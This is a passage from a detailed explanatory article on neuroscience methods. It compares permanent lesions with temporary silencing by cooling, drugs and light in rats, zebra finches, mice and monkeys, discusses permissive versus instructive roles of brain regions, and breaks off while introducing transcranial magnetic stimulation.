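The task can matter as much as the species. An animal can tell left from right by which ear received the sound first or more loudly, but to walk to the correct loudspeaker out of several, it has to work out a position in space. Carnivores with a silenced auditory cortex often go to the wrong loudspeaker on the correct side. The same animals would show a mild or moderate deficit if tested only on telling left from right.

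The effects of species and method are hard to separate in the published experiments. In Slonina and colleagues' table, every temporary silencing experiment on carnivores used cooling, every one on rodents used drugs, engineered receptors or light, and there were none on primates. A difference between cats silenced by cooling and mice silenced with light could therefore come from the animal or the technique. The species difference in locating sounds is more convincing because it also appears after permanent lesions.

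### The methods compared

| Method | Onset | Duration | Reach | Passing axons | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent lesion | Immediate or within days, but testing usually waits for recovery from surgery | Permanent | From about a millimetre to a whole area | Aspiration and electric current destroy them; ibotenic acid mostly spares them | Scan or post-mortem |
| Cooling | Minutes | While the pump runs, plus up to an hour | Millimetres, with a ring of partly cooled tissue | Probably blocked only well below 20°C | Thermometer and electrode in the tissue |
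| Muscimol | 10–20 minutes | Hours | Depends on dose and changes over time | Mostly spared | Recordings; salt-water injection |
| Lidocaine | Minutes | Usually under an hour | About 0.9 mm for 3 microlitres | Blocked | Recordings; salt-water injection |
| Engineered receptors | Minutes | Hours | Cells that have the receptor | Mostly spared | Same drug in animals without the receptor |
| Light | Milliseconds | While the light is on, then a rebound | About 0.5 mm to more than 1 mm in mouse cortex | Mostly spared if they lack the protein | Recordings at several distances; same light in animals without the protein |

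## Why song and skilled movement survive lesions but not temporary silencing

Rodents often detect sounds better after losing the auditory cortex than while it is silenced, either because they switch to another pathway or because sudden silencing disturbs the thalamus. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs a behaviour that the animal cannot practise between the lesion and the test. Sound detection is a poor choice because the animal hears sounds all day.

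In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues chose to study two learned skills, a sequence of lever presses in rats and the courtship song of zebra finches. Rats can't practise the presses without a lever, and finches don't sing for a day or two after surgery.

### Lever pressing in rats

The rat task came from the same laboratory, which Bence Ölveczky leads at Harvard. A thirsty rat earns water by pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. At first, a wide range of intervals earns a reward, and the range narrows over 10,000 to 15,000 trials. Each rat develops its own routine to fill the gap between presses. Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015) mentions scratching the wall and a movement like a DJ spinning a record. These individual routines let an experimenter recognise a rat's old skill if it comes back.

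Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015), in *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, destroyed the motor cortex, the part of the cortex most closely tied to controlling movement, in trained rats. On the first day back at the lever, the rats made the same idiosyncratic movements as before. Rats that lost the motor cortex before training never learned the task, even after months. (Slides by Ölveczky (2015) compare 11 such rats with 15 intact ones.)

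Otchy and colleagues then silenced a smaller part of the motor cortex and found a much larger deficit. They injected 100 nanolitres of muscimol on the side opposite the preferred paw in five trained rats, and tested them 90 minutes later. A trial counted as successful if the interval was within 20% of the target, or between 560 and 840 milliseconds for most rats. The share of successful trials dropped sharply, and the paw no longer followed its usual path. Saline injections had no such effect. Each test lasted only ten minutes, to give the rats little chance to compensate for the drug.

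The muscimol is unlikely to have silenced more tissue than the lesions destroyed. Earlier studies that injected ten times this volume affected 4 to 14 cubic millimetres, whereas the lesions were larger than 23 cubic millimetres.

One rat received both treatments, temporary silencing and then a lesion. The usual dose of the silencing drug left it with very few successful trials, so the experimenters cut the concentration from 25 to 1 millimolar, and it still did badly. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Ölveczky then accidentally damaged the rat's motor cortex during an injection and decided to destroy the area with a toxin. Ten days later, with no practice since the damage, the rat pressed the lever as well as ever. This is only one animal, but the result makes it hard to argue that the rats in the two experiments had stored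 the skill in different places.

Exciting the motor cortex also disrupted the skill. In five other rats, the experimenters used optogenetics to excite neurons there, switching the light on at the first lever press in about 30% of trials. The rats succeeded less often in those trials. One second of light had a larger effect, but 50 milliseconds was enough to cause a deficit in the three rats tested that way. The same light produced no visible movement in a resting rat. So the structures that receive signals from the motor cortex may be sensitive to any sudden change in those signals, not only to losing them.

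### Song in zebra finches

A male zebra finch learns a single courtship song. Its core is the motif, a fixed sequence of several syllables that the bird repeats with very little variation. The timing of the song depends on HVC (the letters are its full name), a cluster of neurons in the forebrain. HVC receives excitatory axons from another cluster, Nif (nucleus interface).

Otchy and colleagues used a toxin to destroy Nif on both sides in five birds. When the birds began to sing again two days later, their songs closely resembled the old ones. Another five birds received muscimol injections that temporarily silenced Nif. They typically sang within 20 minutes of the injection, but their songs resembled the babbling of a young bird that has just started to learn. Their syllable lengths were statistically indistinguishable from those of birds that had lost HVC altogether.

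That similarity could mean that muscimol had leaked into HVC. To check, the experimenters injected the same dose 0.3 to 0.5 mm above Nif, which is closer to HVC, and the song did not change. In two birds, a third of the dose in Nif itself ruined the song just as badly. Salt water in Nif did nothing. Together, these controls make a leak into HVC very unlikely. (An earlier study had silenced Nif in adult finches without any obvious effect on song. Otchy and colleagues regard its conclusions as tentative, partly because of uncertainty about how much of the drug the birds received.)

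### Recording from HVC after a lesion

Birds with two-sided Nif lesions were silent for the first two days, when any remote effect should have been largest. To see what happened in that time, Otchy and colleagues implanted a stimulating electrode at Nif and recording electrodes in HVC on the same side. After the birds recovered from surgery, the experimenters passed a current of 50 microamperes for 30 to 40 seconds, in the middle of a song, to destroy Nif. They did this in 11 birds and analysed the four in which the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif.

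The song stopped at once and resumed after 1.3 hours on average. Some of the first vocalisations did not resemble the old song at all. Still, the song was disrupted less than with muscimol on both sides, probably because both hemispheres control it. By the second day, the song was back to normal.

HVC's background firing dropped immediately after the lesion and then recovered with a time constant of 3.4 hours. If the recovery was exponential, the share of the lost firing that had returned after t hours was

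share = 1 − e^(−t / 3.4)

This gives 63% after 3.4 hours and 95% after about 10 hours. HVC's activity during song took longer to recover. On the day of the lesion, its pattern was consistent from song to song but very different from the pattern before the lesion. By the third day, the old pattern had returned, apart from the drift that such recordings normally show.

All 11 birds received the current, which destroyed anywhere from none to all of Nif. The more of Nif a bird lost, the less HVC's activity resembled the old pattern (correlation −0.91), so the loss of Nif explains the change better than a shock to HVC from the current itself.

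Researchers studying diaschisis in stroke patients usually have to infer at least one step between the damage and the symptom. In these birds, Otchy and colleagues observed the lesion, the drop in activity in an intact region, the behavioural deficit, and the recovery of both activity and behaviour.

### A chain model of HVC

To explain the recovery, they modelled HVC as a chain of 1,200 neurons in 80 groups of 15, with every neuron exciting all the neurons in the next group. A pulse to the first group starts the song, and activity passes down the chain. Each neuron also gets its own input from Nif, which varies during the song but is the same in every song.

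A model neuron rests at −60 millivolts and fires at −50. The average effect of Nif is the input current divided by the membrane's leak conductance:

97 nA/cm² ÷ 0.1 mS/cm² = 0.97 mV

Nif therefore supplies only about a tenth of the 10 millivolts that a neuron needs to reach its threshold, and most of the rest must come from the previous group. When Nif's input disappears, some neurons in a group fail to reach their threshold, so the next group receives fewer pulses. That group then fires late or not at all, and the deficit grows along the chain. The simulated songs slow down, and many stop before the end.

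In the model, a neuron's threshold then falls by 0.001 millivolts after each song in which it stays silent and rises by the same amount after each song in which it fires too much. A neuron would need about 970 silent songs to make up for 0.97 millivolts. Over a few thousand simulated songs, activity speeds up again along the chain and reaches the end more often.

The model predicted that real birds would break off more songs and sing more slowly just after a lesion, and both happened after one-sided lesions. But two other rules, one that reduces the leak and one that strengthens the connections between neurons, worked about as well as changing the threshold, so the model doesn't identify the mechanism.

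The timing of recovery is also a problem for the model. In the model, neurons adjust only when the chain runs, but the birds with two-sided lesions had recovered before they sang again. The chain may run silently during sleep, when many researchers think HVC replays the song. In the birds with one-sided lesions, the old pattern of activity returned mostly overnight, while its overall strength recovered during the day. This difference is tentative, though, because there were only four birds and the daytime improvement in the pattern narrowly missed statistical significance.

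### Recovery without practice

Recovery through relearning or new strategies needs practice, which the rats and the birds with two-sided lesions did not have. Relearning would also be unlikely to reproduce a rat's own routine of scratches and paw movements. Since rats without a motor cortex can't learn the task, a lesioned rat is very unlikely to have relearned it.

In *Unsupervised restoration of a complex learned behavior after large-scale neuronal perturbation*, Wang, Torok and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether finches need practice to recover their song. They genetically disrupted most of the excitatory neurons in HVC itself. The song degraded severely, then recovered fully within two weeks. It improved substantially even in birds prevented from singing during that time.

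Nobody recorded from the structures downstream of the rats' motor cortex while the skill failed and returned. The motor cortex sends signals, in some cases only through relays, to the striatum, thalamus, cerebellum, brainstem and spinal cord, and a disturbance in any of these might have caused the deficit. Muscimol might also have weakened the paw or made it clumsy. A lesioned rat spends ten days walking, eating and grooming before its test, so it gets plenty of practice using its paws, though none at the lever. If the deficit was in the paw and this practice corrected it, the skill would still be stored outside the motor cortex, but the recovery would not have been spontaneous.

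In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) silenced neurons that project to the striatum in trained rats. Silencing those in the motor cortex had no effect, but silencing those in the thalamus disrupted the skill, and the rats went back to pressing the lever in ways typical of their species. This supports the view that the trained skill runs on circuits below the cortex, but it doesn't show which of those circuits muscimol had disturbed.

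The conclusion may not apply to every skill. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* reports that silencing the cortex with light stops mice from reaching for a food pellet, including the parts of the movement that need no dexterity. It explains the conflict by noting that the mice had to reach an exact place, while Kawai and colleagues' rats only had to learn an interval. One of those rats did aim precisely at the lever, and its performance dropped after the lesion. Fast silencing could also have disturbed other structures in the mice, so that result alone can't show that reaching depends on the cortex. But Ölveczky accepts that damage to the motor cortex often severely impairs fine movements, and a lasting deficit is much harder to attribute to the suddenness of the change.

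### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues propose that neuroscientists adopt the distinction between permissive and instructive roles that is routine in the study of genetic and molecular networks. Under their definition, what an instructive region supplies must be "not otherwise available to the system implementing the behaviour".

These labels describe a region's role in one behaviour, so the same region can have both. On this account, Nif is permissive for an adult's song but probably instructive for a young bird that is learning to imitate a tutor, because it brings HVC information about sounds. The motor cortex is permissive for pressing the lever in a trained rat and instructive while the rat is learning. (The learning result is open to the usual doubt about lesions. The motor cortex might only provide conditions under which other circuits can learn.)

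The experiments suggest that a region is permissive if silencing it abolishes a behaviour but the behaviour returns without practice after a complete lesion. Recovery from a partial lesion is not enough to show this. Wang and colleagues' birds recovered without practice after partial lesions of HVC, the best candidate for the place that generates the song, presumably because the surviving neurons still carried enough of the sequence to rebuild it. The case for calling Nif permissive is stronger because the toxin destroyed all of it in all five birds.

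Even a complete lesion of Nif shows only that HVC can work without information from Nif. In an intact bird, HVC might still use that information. Overwriting the signal tests this better. Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, excited the ends of Nif's axons inside HVC for up to a second at a time while birds were singing. HVC fired more, but the song did not change. If HVC had been getting the timing of each syllable from Nif, the artificial input should have garbled the song.

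### Whether a steady drive is a contribution

Like the threshold unit's drive, Nif's input makes a real contribution, since an intact finch has it every time it sings and the song degrades into babble when Nif is temporarily silenced. Otchy and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that Nif's capacity to influence the song "is not exercised under normal conditions", unless they mean only that Nif does not steer it. They also measured a lasting effect of two-sided lesions. The birds sang the right syllables in the right form, but more slowly than before for all seven days of the comparison. HVC may need more than seven days to adjust completely, or Nif's input may normally speed the song up a little in a way that HVC can't replace.

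Even if the drive counts as a contribution, the muscimol result does not show that Nif stores the syllables or puts them in order. A researcher who saw a finch lose every recognisable syllable would probably draw that conclusion, but in the model the same collapse follows from a loss of about one millivolt per neuron.

Each neuron in the model receives a different, changing input. But in a chain, each neuron normally fires at one point in the song, so the input it gets around then matters most. A fixed change in the neuron's threshold can replace that input because the song is the same every time. This would not work if Nif's signal determined which of several songs HVC produced.

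Silencing Nif and giving HVC steady excitation in its place would test the drive explanation directly. If the song came back at once, HVC would have been missing only the drive. Otchy and colleagues did not try this.

### Whether HVC can run the song alone

HVC has other inputs, and researchers disagree about how much it needs them. Moll, Kranz and colleagues (2023) found in *Thalamus drives vocal onsets in the zebra finch courtship song* that thalamic input engages a particular group of premotor neurons. If the thalamus has to start each vocalisation, HVC can't be a chain that runs by itself from beginning to end.

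Trusel and colleagues (published in *Nature* in January 2026, according to UT Southwestern, 2026) argue that it can. They stimulated HVC with a 10 to 50 millisecond pulse of light during song. The song broke off in about 87% of trials, and the bird often started again from the beginning, wherever in the song the pulse came. They also destroyed Nif and two other sources of excitation, Av and mMAN, one after another in the same birds. The song got worse temporarily, then returned to its original form.

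The thalamic input comes from a small nucleus called Uva. Earlier researchers had abolished song by destroying Uva with electric current, but the axons that carry HVC's output run beside it. Trusel and colleagues instead used excitotoxic injections, which mostly spare such axons. The injections in 13 birds had three main outcomes.

| Tissue destroyed | Average share of Uva destroyed | Song afterwards |
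|---|---|---|
| Uva and the surrounding thalamus | 99.6% | No motif |
| Surrounding thalamus, but little of Uva | 10.8% | No motif |
| Most of Uva, but little of its surroundings | 87.5% | Complete motif within about a week |

The birds in the last row often sang their introductory notes and then failed to begin the motif. This suggests that Uva helps start the song but isn't needed to move from one syllable to the next. However, an eighth of Uva remained on average, and the birds had about a week to adjust.

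When Trusel and colleagues used light to silence Uva in the middle of a motif, the bird finished that motif but was less likely to start another. A bird has no time to reorganise between two syllables, so the lack of a deficit within the motif is unusually informative. The drop in new motifs shows that the light was having an effect.

They think the evidence conflicts because electrical stimulation of Uva also excites neighbouring areas. Exciting only the Uva neurons that project to HVC stopped the song in about 1% of trials. Exciting the surrounding thalamus as well stopped it in 91%, at the boundaries between syllables. These birds also blinked and stopped moving, as if startled, even when they weren't singing. This is a good reason to doubt the electrical stimulation results, but it doesn't account for Moll and colleagues' finding that thalamic input engages particular neurons.

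None of these birds lost all four inputs at once. The muscimol experiment shows that HVC can produce the song without Nif only after it has had time to adjust.

### Normal song with altered activity

After Nif lesions, HVC's activity during song returned to its old pattern along with the song, but song can also recover while neural activity remains altered. In *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits*, Torok and colleagues used a virus carrying a toxin gene to stop inhibitory neurons in HVC from signalling to other cells. The song became unrecognisable for weeks but closely resembled the original again after about 70 days. At that point, neurons in HVC still fired less at night than in untreated birds, and neurons in RA, the next nucleus on the way to the vocal muscles, fired more.

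Reviewers pointed out that Torok and colleagues had not directly confirmed that the toxin was in inhibitory neurons. That weakens any conclusion about inhibition, but whichever cells the toxin silenced, the song recovered while the firing stayed abnormal. Silencing Nif in a recovered bird might well cause a different deficit than in an untreated bird, even though the two sing equally well.

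## Brief and sustained silencing of the same region

Otchy and colleagues' rats and finches recovered without practice, but most animals practise between a lesion and the last test. When those animals recover, an intact region may have returned to normal after the lesion disturbed it, which would mean the lost region was permissive. Alternatively, another region may have taken over the lost region's function, which would mean the lost region was instructive.

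A deficit that appears during brief silencing and fades after a lesion fits both explanations. To tell them apart, experimenters have used light to silence a region for about as long as an animal needs to recover from a lesion, then let the region work again.

### Barrel cortex and practice

A mouse's barrel cortex receives touch signals from its large whiskers. Hong, Lacefield and colleagues (2018), in *Sensation, movement and learning in the absence of barrel cortex*, trained mice to find a pole in the dark with a single whisker. A mouse started each trial by holding down a lever. The pole then moved either within reach of the whisker or away from it, and the mouse earned water by releasing the lever when it felt the pole.

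Light that blocked about 95% of excitatory firing in the barrel cortex made ten mice worse at detecting a pole with their whiskers, though they stayed well above chance. They swept their whiskers less vigorously and touched the pole less often. They also needed stronger or more frequent contact before they responded, so the silencing impaired both movement and touch.

Hong and colleagues then removed the barrel cortex opposite the whisker by aspiration in 11 mice. These mice did badly the next day, but in their second session they scored as well as before the lesion. They still relied on the whisker rather than another sense, because their performance fell to chance when the experimenters removed it. The barrel cortex in the other hemisphere had not taken over, since removing it as well made no difference.

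Another eight mice rested for three days before their first test. They did about as badly in that session as the mice tested after one day and then recovered more gradually, so recovery depended on experience of the task rather than on time alone.

This seems to favour a takeover. But if a new region were learning the task from scratch, one might expect gradual improvement within a session, and the mice tested after one day did not show it. Their performance jumped between the first session and the second. A disturbed region might also need practice to recover, if its neurons adjust only while they are in use, as in the chain model of HVC. Hong and colleagues leave both explanations open.

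In eight mice, the lesion also damaged the dorsolateral striatum, which lies below the cortex, and these mice did not recover. The striatum receives whisker signals through the thalamus as well as from the barrel cortex. It could take over the task after a cortical lesion, or it could have been doing the task all along.

Mice can learn to detect a pole without the barrel cortex. Nine of 14 mice that lost it before training reached the required score, compared with 11 of 17 intact mice, and the two groups learned at about the same speed. But this is a simple task. According to *A tactile discrimination task to study neuronal dynamics in freely-moving mice*, mice that use their whiskers to distinguish openings of different widths need an intact barrel cortex to learn at normal speed and to perform normally.

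### Lesions and equally long silencing of the auditory cortex

O'Sullivan, Weible and Wehr (2019), in *Auditory Cortex Contributes to Discrimination of Pure Tones*, gave mice the same amount of time to adjust to a lesion as to silencing. The mice licked at one port after a low tone (4 kHz) and at another after a high one (13 kHz). The experimenters implanted electrodes in the auditory cortex before training to avoid a long wait after surgery. On the day of the lesion, they tested each mouse in the morning, passed a current through the electrodes for 45 seconds to make the lesion, and tested the mouse again once it was alert, usually about four hours later.

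| Knockout of the auditory cortex | Mice | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light during the half-second tone, on 10% of trials | 9 | 90% | 75% |
| Lesion, tested about 4 hours later | 5 | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| Light for 4 hours, then a test with the light still on | 5 | 93.4% | 76.6% |

They also looked for a faster recovery by silencing the cortex for 20 trials at a time. Performance fell by 12 percentage points on the first silenced trial and improved substantially on the second, but never returned to normal. Blocks of 200 trials, which took about 20 minutes, brought no further improvement.

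O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that homeostatic regulation cannot explain why the lesioned mice did so well. Neurons that receive signals from the auditory cortex had four hours to adjust in both experiments, yet the deficit disappeared only after the lesion. They suggest that injury, unlike a loss of activity alone, triggers a rapid switch to another pathway.

However, the two knockouts also differed in extent. The lesions destroyed 57% of the auditory cortex on average, while the light reached all of it. The surviving tissue may have been enough to distinguish two tones so far apart. Lesion size did not predict performance, but with five mice this is weak evidence against this explanation.

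The light also silenced the cortex only partly. For long periods, the experimenters pulsed the light 100 times a second, which only halved spontaneous firing in recordings from other mice. Downstream neurons therefore lost less input than they would have after a complete lesion, and may have adjusted less.

O'Sullivan and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the mismatch, which doesn't require any special effect of injury. Another circuit may always be able to tell the tones apart, but the mouse ignores it as long as the auditory cortex provides some activity to base a choice on. Weak or distorted signals from the cortex could then impair performance more than losing the cortex entirely.

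The same mismatch occurs in sound detection. *Midbrain encodes sound detection behavior without auditory cortex* reports that mice with lesions even learned the task as quickly as intact mice.

### Old memories and the hippocampus

A mouse that has received electric shocks in a chamber freezes when it returns there. Damaging the hippocampus a day after the shocks usually abolishes this memory, but damaging it several weeks later often has no effect. Many researchers concluded that old memories no longer depend on the hippocampus.

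Goshen, Brodsky and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Dynamics of Retrieval Strategies for Remote Memories* by using light to silence CA1, one part of the hippocampus, in mice. They compared the share of time these mice and control mice spent freezing.

| Age of the memory | When the light was on | Freezing with CA1 silenced | Freezing in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | During the test only | 27% | 73% |
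| 4 weeks | From 30 minutes before the test until its end | 68% | 70% |
| 4 weeks, same mice the next day | During the test only | 28% | 56% |
| 1 day | From 30 minutes before the test until its end | 4% | 32% |

Briefly silencing CA1 blocked recall of the old memory, but silencing it for half an hour before the test did not. Equally long silencing still blocked recall of a one-day-old memory, so the difference was not due to the light losing its effect. However, only four mice with CA1 silenced and three controls took the test of an old memory after prolonged silencing.

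Goshen and colleagues argue that the hippocampus normally retrieves even old memories, but that other structures can take over within half an hour if it is silenced. They suspected that the anterior cingulate cortex does this, and measured c-Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. Brief silencing of CA1 reduced c-Fos in the cingulate cortex below normal, while prolonged silencing raised it above normal. Silencing the cingulate cortex itself impaired old memories, even when the silencing started half an hour before the test.

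But the cingulate cortex could have held the memory all along and depended on excitation from the hippocampus. The mice had recovered by the time the test began, so they did not need to practise recalling the memory. In this respect they resemble the finches more than the mice without a barrel cortex. High activity in the cingulate cortex would be consistent with it having become more excitable after losing an input.

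The next day's test may be consistent with this, even though a region that has adjusted to losing its input should still work when it loses that input again. CA1 had been working normally since the day before, and if the cingulate cortex can adjust within half an hour, it may well be able to undo the adjustment overnight.

### A three-stage test of the visual cortex

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) turned this sequence of brief, sustained and brief silencing into a general test in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*. They applied it to the primary visual cortex (V1), the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex.

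A mouse with its head fixed in place watched a screen and earned water by licking when a patch of stripes, which varied in contrast, appeared. The mouse's threshold was the contrast at which its lick rate was halfway between its false-alarm rate and its highest rate, so a higher threshold means worse detection.

Lesions gave an ambiguous result. Seven mice that lost V1 by aspiration had higher thresholds the next day and had recovered substantially, but not completely, after 7 to 10 days. The visual part of the thalamus had lost many neurons on the side of the lesion, which might explain the remaining deficit.

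Quintana and colleagues then trained 13 mice whose excitatory neurons in V1 made a protein that silences them under blue light. In the first stage, which lasted six sessions, the light came on for about two seconds on a third of the trials. In the second stage, it stayed on throughout six daily sessions of about 57 minutes each. The third stage repeated the first, but the team analysed only four of its six sessions because they had shown some mice the wrong contrasts in the other two. An extra session between stages was half brief silencing and half sustained silencing.

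These schedules differ greatly in how long V1 is silent. The mice completed about 375 trials per session, or one every nine seconds. Two seconds of light on every third trial therefore silenced V1 for only about 7% of each session, and V1 worked normally between sessions.

In recordings from three mice, brief light reduced firing by 83% when the patch had full contrast, and 40 minutes of continuous light reduced it by 76%. Firing returned to its earlier level when the light went off.

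#### Predictions and results

Four hypotheses predict a deficit at first and recovery during sustained silencing. They differ in what should happen later.

| Hypothesis | At the start of later sustained sessions | When brief silencing returns |
|---|---|---|
| V1 supplies a drive, and the region that needs it adjusts for good | No deficit | No deficit |
| V1 supplies a drive, and the adjustment fades when V1 works again | Deficit | Deficit |
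| V1 supplies information, and the mouse switches to another route for good | No deficit | No deficit |
| V1 supplies information, and the mouse uses another route only during sustained silencing | No deficit | Deficit |
| **Result** | **No deficit** | **Deficit** |

Brief silencing sharply raised the mice's thresholds. The mice did not improve significantly when continuous light began halfway through the first combined session, but they recovered over the next six sessions. On the sixth day, their thresholds under continuous light did not differ significantly from those without light on the first full day of the third stage (p = 0.15).

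It is less clear how quickly the mice recovered. Quintana and colleagues report a substantial recovery on the first full day of continuous light, but they give the p-values for that day the other way round in a figure caption. If the caption is right, the mice were still significantly worse than normal that day. They put recovery at one to two days in the abstract of an earlier (2023) version of *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*.

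The deficit returned within half a session of brief silencing. By the fourth full session of the third stage, it was about as large as at the end of the first stage.

### Whether V1 is instructive

Quintana and colleagues consider the third stage the most informative, because a mouse that no longer depended on V1 should have coped with brief silencing. The deficit returned, which shows that whatever changed was reversible. This rules out a permanent switch to another route, but it equally rules out a permanent adjustment to a lost drive, so V1 could have been either permissive or instructive.

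The argument that V1 is instructive therefore depends mostly on how the mice performed at the start of each session of sustained silencing. If another region had adjusted to losing V1's input and then readjusted overnight, when V1 was active again, the mice should have started badly every day. But their hit rate in the first fifth of a session was about the same as at the end of the previous one (p = 0.82).

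This check could miss a fast adjustment. A fifth of a session is about 11 minutes, or 75 trials, so poor performance in the first minute would hardly lower the average. The experimenters also switched the light on before the session began, which gave the brain some extra time to adjust.

The first combined session makes this less likely, because the mice completed about 200 trials under continuous light without recovering significantly. An adjustment that slow could not have finished within the first few trials of later sessions unless it sped up with repetition. Learning often speeds up this way. Homeostatic regulation might too, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

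The adjustment might instead last overnight because it changes only while the mouse is doing the task, like the thresholds in the HVC model. If so, a session of brief silencing would undo it, because V1 is active 93% of the time. This is possible, but V1 also sends signals to regions such as the superior colliculus whenever the mouse looks around its cage, so neurons there would have plenty of opportunity to readjust between sessions.

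Quintana and colleagues' explanation also requires a change that lasts overnight but disappears within half a session. They propose that decision-making circuits rely on V1 whenever it is available and do not use other sources, even on the occasional trial when V1 is silent. After enough time without V1, the circuits learn to use another source. This fits the results, but nobody recorded from those circuits while the mice recovered and relapsed.

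#### Other explanations for the recovery

The light left 17 to 24% of V1's firing intact, and the mice may have learned to make better use of it. Lesioned mice recovered substantially without this firing, so substantial recovery doesn't require it. It could help explain why silenced mice seem to have recovered more fully, although they also had the advantage of an undamaged thalamus.

The recordings lasted 40 minutes and came from mice that were not doing the task, so they don't show how much V1 fired at the end of a session or on the sixth day. The light must still have been working in the third stage, since the deficit came back. If the mice relied on the activity remaining in V1, then V1 would be instructive, but no other region would have taken over.

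The visual cortex in the other hemisphere could also have helped. The experimenters silenced or removed V1 only on the left and covered the mouse's left eye during the silencing experiments. Signals from the right eye go mainly to the left hemisphere, but some go to the right.

The mice may also have changed how readily they licked. During brief silencing most trials are normal, so a mouse can lick only when it sees the patch clearly, and on silenced trials the patch may look too faint. During sustained silencing every patch may look faint, so the mouse has to lick at fainter patches to get water. It would still do this the next day and stop once most trials were normal again. The results seem to fit this pattern.

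In a standard model of detection, a mouse licks when a noisy signal exceeds a criterion. If the signal grows in proportion to contrast, lowering the criterion from 2 to 1 standard deviations above the noise average reduces the threshold, as Quintana and colleagues define it, by about 40%, even though the mouse sees no better. The false-alarm rate should also rise, from about 2% to 16%, so comparing false alarms between the stages would help to test this explanation.

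Whether V1 counts as instructive also depends on the definition. Otchy and colleagues call a region instructive only if it provides something the system can't get elsewhere, so V1 is not instructive if the mice detected the patches by another route. Quintana and colleagues use the word for a region whose information the animal normally relies on, and they call V1 the "default circuit". The evidence supports this weaker claim fairly well.

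### Fading deficits in monkeys

In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal cortex, many neurons change their firing as a monkey decides where to look. Researchers who silenced LIP had found little or no effect on these decisions. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that the monkeys had compensated. They silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue as two of the earlier studies and followed the deficit from trial to trial.

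Two monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. All four answered by looking at a target on the left or right. Three received muscimol in LIP on one side of the brain, and the fourth had engineered receptors there that respond to clozapine.

In the first 100 trials of the first muscimol session, or of a session with a high dose of clozapine, every monkey chose the target opposite the silenced side less often than before. In sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys were initially right on about 60% of trials when the correct target was opposite the silenced side, compared with 80 to 100% when it was on the silenced side. After about 500 trials, the bias had almost disappeared. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also shrank from one session to the next, despite at least three days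 off between sessions.

Recordings showed that LIP stayed silent throughout the sessions. A researcher who averaged over a long session, or tested only after several injections, could easily have concluded that LIP has little to do with these decisions.

At the end of some sessions, the experimenters offered two of the monkeys a piece of fruit on each side. Both still strongly preferred the piece on the unaffected side, although their bias in the decision task had faded. If the task bias had faded because a disturbed region returned to normal, one might expect the fruit bias to fade too. The difference therefore favours task-specific learning as the explanation, unless choosing fruit depends on a different region. Another area need not have taken over LIP's function, since a monkey that keeps missing rewards on one side could learn to choose that side more often.

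Brain scans provide some evidence that other areas are involved. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* reports that monkeys with LIP silenced in one hemisphere sometimes chose a target on the affected side despite their bias against it. On those trials, several frontal, parietal and temporal areas in both hemispheres were more active than usual. The extra activity may have made those choices possible, but areas can also become more active because they have lost inhibition.

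Some compensation may take less than a second. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons that preferred the same direction of motion. Two monkeys then chose that direction less often. The effect weakened over each session and was largely absent on trials in which the moving dots and the light lasted longer than 350 milliseconds.

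Brief silencing can also immediately change the activity of other neurons in the same region, so they may not behave as they would in an intact brain. In *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, Denny, Lebois and Ramirez (2017) describe an experiment on mice that had learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine. Silencing the 6% of CA1 neurons that had been active there made other, previously quiet CA1 neurons fire, and the mice lost their preference.

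## What a magnetic pulse does to the brain

Fetsch and colleagues' monkeys seemed to compensate within about a third of a second, so a knockout may have to be very brief to show what a region normally does. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) is brief enough and needs no surgery, so researchers can use it in healthy people. An experimenter holds a coil against the head and sends a current through it for about a thousandth of a second or less. The pulse makes some neurons fire, and any silence comes afterwards, although many researchers treat the effect as a brief, reversible lesion.

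### From the coil to the cortex

Anthony Barker and colleagues introduced TMS in 1985, when they used a coil over the motor cortex to make a hand muscle twitch. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, put the current at about 5,000 amperes. The magnetic field climbs to between 1 and 3 tesla, roughly the strength of an MRI scanner's, in 50 to 100 microseconds, and skin and bone do not weaken it. Because the field is changing, it induces an electric field in the tissue:

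E = −∂A/∂t − ∇φ

E is the electric field. The first term is the part that the coil induces directly, where A is the magnetic vector potential, which rises and falls with the current in the coil. The second term comes from charge that collects where tissues of different conductivity meet, such as where the brain meets the fluid around it. The same pulse can therefore produce different electric fields in two people whose cortex folds differently.

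A rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose the magnetic field is uniform and rises by 1 tesla in 100 microseconds, and ignore the second term. Around a ring of tissue with a radius of 2 cm, the electric field is then

E = (radius ÷ 2) × (rise in magnetic field ÷ time) = 0.01 m × 10,000 T/s = 100 volts per metre

or 0.1 volts across each millimetre. A real coil's field is not uniform, but fields in the cortex are usually of this order.

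The electric field weakens quickly with depth. Most experimenters use a figure-of-eight coil, whose two loops reinforce each other where they meet. Its field falls to half its maximum 1.2–1.4 cm below the surface of the cortex. Researchers measure focality by dividing the volume in which the field is at least half its maximum by this depth. This gives an area of 8–12 square centimetres for figure-of-eight coils and 50–70 for round ones. An area of 10 square centimetres and a depth of 1.3 cm give a volume of 13 cubic centimetres, far more brain than any of the drug injections or cooling loops reached. No coil can stimulate a deep structure such as the thalamus directly without stimulating the cortex above it more strongly.

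### Where the firing starts

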